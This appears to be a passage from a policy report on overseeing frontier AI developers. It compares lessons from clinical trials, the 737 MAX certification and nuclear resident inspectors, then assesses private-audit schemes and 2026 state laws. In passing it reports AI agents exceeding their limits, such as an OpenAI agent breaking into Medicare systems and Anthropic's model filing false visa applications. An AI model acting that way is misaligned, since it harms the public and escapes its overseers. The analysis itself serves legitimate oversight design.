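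Registration may also have changed trial results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a benefit, and trials that found no effect became more common after that. We would expect this if researchers could no longer pick whichever outcome looked best, but heart treatment also improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new drug to do better than existing care.

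Most of this evidence comes from university researchers, who needed no special access because the registry is public. The FDA does not publish running compliance figures, so the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* tracks overdue trials by sponsor. Goldacre and colleagues spent between one and seven hours checking each trial's outcomes.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

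When a clinical trial sponsor leaves a registry entry blank, the gap is visible. Aircraft regulators had a harder time spotting what was missing from the many documents Boeing sent them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of every new airliner, but it leaves many of the checks to manufacturers. Boeing paid a unit of about 1,500 employees to examine designs and test results on the agency's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff. Delegation saves public money and uses the engineers who know the aircraft best. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash under this kind of system, from February 2009 to January 2025, so it is not obviously reckless.

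Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those of older 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that pushed the nose down automatically, based on a single sensor. False readings made the software push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

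Boeing withheld safety information about the 737 MAX from the FAA, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, activated by mistake. He judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the session, but none of them told the agency. Boeing also learned in 2017 that a warning light for disagreement between the aircraft's two sensors did not work on most of the fleet, but it told the FAA only after the first crash.

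Boeing designed its MCAS software to act only at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but that key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing later admitted, in settling a criminal case, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022. The agency could still have corrected the deception if its own staff had shared what they knew. Something similar happened in Australia, where OpenAI's email about Medicare took nine days to reach the AI Safety Institute from a security inbox.

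The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness of the MCAS function" even though Boeing had sent it documents about the software. The documents were long and scattered, and none assessed MCAS as a whole. The panel thought that FAA specialists would probably have demanded a separate analysis if they had understood the details, because the software used part of the tail in a way the rules had not anticipated. Boeing deserves some of the blame for the scattered documents, but the panel also recommended that the FAA review whether its Boeing office had enough experienced engineers.

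A stricter duty to disclose would have addressed the 2012 simulator session, but it would have done little about the scattered documents and might have produced more of them. The panel thought that the FAA could safely delegate a great deal if it stayed closely enough involved to judge the manufacturer's work.

Understanding the danger did not guarantee a quick response either. In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the 737 MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency had already reminded pilots of the emergency procedure. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

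### How the law and the inspections changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input, and face penalties for withholding this information. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and managers may not pressure these employees. The agency must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the approval of certain critical new features. The act also protects whistleblowers at manufacturers and authorises money to hire engineers and specialists in software and human behaviour.

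The Act dealt with much of what had gone wrong with MCAS, but it concentrated on how the FAA approves designs. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The panel's design was fine, but investigators found that the aircraft had apparently left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. That June, Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had been "too hands off" with Boeing, paying too much attention to paperwork and too little to inspection. The FAA then put more inspectors on the factory floor.

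### Inspectors with an office at the reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors permanently at nuclear plants in the late 1970s, so that someone from the agency would see how a plant ran from day to day.

The programme was still new when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the staff at Three Mile Island. The NRC then expanded the programme, aiming to have at least two inspectors living near each plant and working only there.

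These resident inspectors can see about as much as the plant's own employees. Federal rules require the owner to give them an office and immediate, unfettered access, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. The rules also bar employees from warning colleagues that an inspector is coming. An inspector can therefore walk into the control room unannounced or read the log of faults that workers reported overnight.

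An inspector who spends years at the same plant may become friends with its managers and start to see problems the way they do. The NRC therefore moves inspectors to another site after at most seven years, though each newcomer then has to learn the plant again. It's hard to say how well rotation works, because the NRC rotates all its inspectors and there is no comparison group. Rotation can weaken an inspector's ties to one plant's managers, but it does not stop the inspector from hoping for a job in the industry.

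Davis-Besse later showed that inspectors with access to a plant can still miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed them on. The NRC also regarded the plant's owner as a good performer and so asked it fewer questions.

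### Which lessons carry over to AI

The industries differ from frontier AI in ways that help some of the comparisons and weaken others.

| | Clinical trials | Airliners | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | A trial often takes more than a year | A new version takes years to design and certify | Plants run for decades | Major new models every few months |
| Whom the regulator oversees | Thousands of sponsors | Two companies make most large airliners | Just over 50 American sites | Perhaps five to ten American developers |
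| Maturity of tests | Well-established methods | Detailed standards, weaker on software and pilots' reactions | Detailed physical measurements | Tests predict real-world harm poorly |
| Can officials measure harm? | Usually, by comparing groups of patients | Yes, crashes are obvious | Yes for radiation, though serious accidents are rare | Partly: they can count break-ins once someone finds them |

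AI regulators should find it much easier than the FDA to enforce a deadline, because the FDA has thousands of sponsors to chase, while one official could remind ten AI developers. Those developers also resemble the large, experienced sponsors that reported best. For both reasons, the 40.9% figure is probably too pessimistic a forecast for AI filings. But although having few firms makes a missing report easy to notice, it does not help a regulator spot a fact left out of a report. The FAA had even fewer manufacturers to watch, and Boeing still kept the simulator result from it.

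Regulators also find it harder to punish a firm when an industry has only a few. The US government could fine a minor drug company without much consequence, but grounding the planes built by the country's only maker of large airliners is a serious step, and so would be restricting one of the few leading AI developers.

A one-year reporting deadline would be too long for AI. If capabilities double every four months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated in April 2026, the reported results would be for a model with about an eighth of the capability of the newest one. Inspector rotation would also have to work differently. Seven years at one AI company would cover many generations of models, but an inspector who moved every two years would have worked at most of the leading companies within a decade or two.

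Delegating certification to company engineers transfers badly to AI. A Boeing engineer acting for the FAA can check a design against a written standard that took decades to develop. An AI company's engineer would have few such standards, so certifying that a model was safe would mostly be a matter of personal opinion. Advance registration of tests transfers better because it doesn't require anyone to agree on the right test. Under Guha and colleagues' proposal, AI developers would register safety tests before running them, and an official could then check whether they reported what they had promised. The check would take hours of reading and require no access to the model. Experience with clinical trials suggests that the registry should also keep every old version of an entry and publish filing dates even where the contents stay secret, so that outsiders can count late filings.

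Aviation regulators learned of the problem with MCAS when an aircraft crashed, and a second crash within five months removed most of the doubt. AI overseers can't count on such clear signals. The first false visa application from Anthropic's model went unnoticed for about four months, and OpenAI took weeks to notice what its agent had done at Medicare. The evidence of an AI incident is often in the company's own logs, which strengthens the case for giving overseers access like the NRC's. Australia's parliamentary committee similarly proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies.

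Such evaluators would also need colleagues who could tell them which log entries mattered. Inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had an office on site and had seen signs of the corrosion, but the acid continued to eat through the steel.

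## Using private auditors in place of government expertise

Governments could license private auditors to do most of the inspection of AI developers, and then check the auditors' work. Companies already hire outside accountants to audit their finances. Governments would need fewer specialists of their own, and auditing firms could pay market salaries and hire without civil-service rules.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed version of this idea. Auditors would use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Depending on the audit, they could study a model's internal workings, see how the company allocates its computing power and interview staff.

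Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material and takes less on trust. Only a level 4 auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In the invented test report, a level 2 auditor would have a fair chance of finding the 14 successes in the company's records, but a company determined to hide them might still manage to.

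### The case against relying on governments

Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely entirely on governments having the necessary "technical expertise, capacity, and agility". The EU AI Office's slow hiring supports their concern, but the British institute's growth to more than 100 technical staff doesn't. Their example of outside testing leading companies to fix flaws is the work of the British institute and CAISI, which are both government bodies.

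The risk of political interference may be a better argument for private auditors. The Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and it would have more trouble silencing several private firms. But developers might silence the auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can already strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

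They also keep an important role for the state. They want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They think auditing complements regulation, because auditors need meaningful standards to audit against and companies need strong reasons to meet them.

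Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. These organisations might get more work if governments adopted the plan. Another co-author works for Fathom, which the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names as the source of California's bill on private auditors. The paper and the bill are therefore not fully independent endorsements of the idea.

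### Four schemes from 2026

California and Illinois passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, members of Congress drafted a federal scheme, and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Transformer's account of the federal draft does not cover the points left blank in the table.

| | California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois: SB 315 | Draft Great American AI Act | White House accord |
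|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | No | Yes, every year from 2028, if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Yes | Signatories promised one, without legal force |
| Who picks the auditor? | Normally the developer | The developer | Apparently the developer, from licensed auditors | The developer |
| Who pays? | Normally the developer | The developer | | Not specified |
| What may the auditor see? | What the developer agrees to show | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | | Not specified |
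| Who reads the report? | The developer | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | | A committee of the developer's board |
| Must the developer act on it? | No | It can ignore recommendations, but the state can penalise violations | No | The committee is supposed to make sure that problems get fixed |

**California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California bills on 9 September. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, so someone at the agency will have to judge their quality. The agency must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.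 Companies' engineers will therefore help shape the criteria for their own auditors, which is an obvious route to regulatory capture.

The companion law sets a much lower bar for auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 auditors must register before they can sell or conduct audits of whether AI systems comply with California law. To register, an auditor must supply its business details, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedure, but it does not have to take an exam. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The report must list any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which would help readers judge how far to trust the report.

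However, California does not routinely receive these findings under either law. The designated organisations must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but only on matters such as their methods and funding.

Even a registry of auditors costs money to run. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the scheme. The upper figure is as much as Congress gives CAISI for testing models.

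Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first American law requiring independent audits of frontier developers on 6 July, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and bars developers from making the auditor's fee depend on the result. Developers can require auditors to read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies.

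The Illinois auditor has to check whether the company followed its own published safety framework and the law's disclosure rules, which is narrower than checking whether its models are safe. If the developer in the invented example had promised in its framework to test its models without their safeguards and report the results, an auditor who found the 14 missing successes would have to report a deviation. If the framework didn't specify which version to test, the auditor might have no deviation to report, unless the company's public statements about catastrophic risk were misleading.

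The law gives state officials no clear right to the full audit report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency-management agency and attorney general. If those offices ask for more, the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. Lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, since another clause exempts any in the state's possession from public-records requests.

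Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An audit that reveals a broken promise could therefore lead to penalties if the auditor reports it clearly enough for lawyers to use.

An annual audit will also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want those conclusions to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. They would combine periodic audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents, whereas Illinois requires only the annual audit.

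The draft Great American AI Act would require every frontier developer to have an auditor licensed by CAISI, but Transformer notes that developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. Licensing would at least let the government exclude bad auditors, which Illinois can't easily do because its law leaves developers to find a competent auditor themselves.

**The White House accord.** On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories promised internal controls, an internal team and an independent outside "auditor or evaluator" to check them, and a board committee to receive the reports. The controls are meant,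 among other things, to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

On paper, the accord goes further than Illinois in one respect, because the board committee is supposed to make sure that any problems get fixed. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a test method. The companies will meet to write the standards themselves. By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

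The accord and the California laws also let companies choose not to take part. Brundage and colleagues worry that if only some companies undergo audits, the careful ones will bear the cost and the public will still be exposed to risks from the least careful.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the signatories had already promised something more ambitious. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

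Embedded evaluators could in principle see an incident in the logs the day it happened, instead of reading about it in an annual report. They might have spotted OpenAI's Medicare break-in before August, but only if they were monitoring training runs and knew what to look for.

Amodei and Altman's pledges were voluntary, so these evaluators would have no legal right of access, unlike the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. In November, the Associated Press reported that both men were promoting the work of independent evaluators, but that their companies could still limit the evaluators' access or do without their evaluations. A company could therefore keep its pledge for years, then withdraw it as soon as an evaluator found something serious. The Australian parliamentary committee's proposal avoids this weakness because the government would place the experts.

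### Would an auditor report bad news about a client?

An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to please it. Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but the developer can hire a different auditor next year. The problem is worse in AI than in accounting because there are few customers. If five to ten American firms build frontier systems, an auditor that upsets one of them may lose a large part of its business.

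Licensing gives an auditor more to lose by hiding a problem. Suppose a firm audits three developers for $5 million a year each. If it reports a serious problem and the client leaves, it loses $5 million a year. If it hides the problem and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all $15 million a year. If the client is certain to leave, reporting is the better financial choice only when the chance of getting caught is above one in three.

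If private auditors did ten audits a year, the government would have to redo four, chosen at random, to deter whitewashing, even if its staff caught every whitewashed report they re-examined. If they caught only half, they would have to redo seven. Fewer checks might be enough in practice, because real auditors also care about their reputation and about breaking the law. But the government would have to repeat more audits if its staff were less skilled.

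Assigning auditors at random would remove much of their incentive to hide problems. If a public body drew the auditor's name from a list and paid it from a levy on developers, a developer could not punish a harsh report by switching auditors. Even a small chance of losing its licence would then outweigh what the auditor gained by hiding problems. A levy is plausible, since New York already charges large developers for the cost of running its AI law. Brundage and colleagues say that payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients should "urgently be explored". Neither state adopted such a model in 2026, and the accord doesn't include one.

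Because auditors specialise, random assignment might send a firm that works on biological weapons to examine a company's network security, so the public body would have to know which firms could do which job. Random assignment also doesn't address the conflict of interest of individual auditors who hope to work for a developer. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids them from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit.

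**Liability** could make developers want good audits. The first version of SB 813's auditing scheme gave a developer a defence against lawsuits if an approved body had certified its model. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. This seems the right choice while nobody knows how good the auditors will be, because a strong defence would have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient auditor. But the weaker protection also gives developers less reason to buy an audit.

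An insurer has a better reason to want an honest audit, because it has to cover the losses if the auditor misses something. Brundage and colleagues hope that audits will make AI risks easier to insure. But they also report that some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether, and a catastrophe could cost more than an insurer can pay.

Standards are a harder problem than payment. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 premature because no objective standards existed for judging auditors. Businesses have an interest in avoiding audits, but the final law somewhat supports the Chamber's point, since it requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still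 no standard process for testing how safely agents act. Testers might check that an agent booked the right flight and miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Using private auditors doesn't by itself fill this gap in the science, and two honest firms might reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### How much expertise would a government still need?

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. Much of that role would be testing the auditors. If re-examining one audit took five specialists three months, a team of five could redo four a year. With a few more people to license auditors and review their standards, a government might need only 10 to 15 specialists, far fewer than the British institute employs.

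These specialists would have to be very good. A junior official can't tell an experienced auditor that its test was too easy, and even the FAA had trouble judging Boeing's work. The specialists would also need a legal right to see the full reports, because Illinois lets developers redact what the state receives and California doesn't collect the findings. To repeat the tests, they would need the same access to the models as the auditors, and enough computing power.

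The government would also need staff for work it can't delegate, such as testing models against classified information about weapons or deciding whether to restrict a model after an alarming audit. Private auditors could therefore spare it much of the routine inspection and most of the hiring, but it would still have to hire a few of the people who are hardest to recruit.
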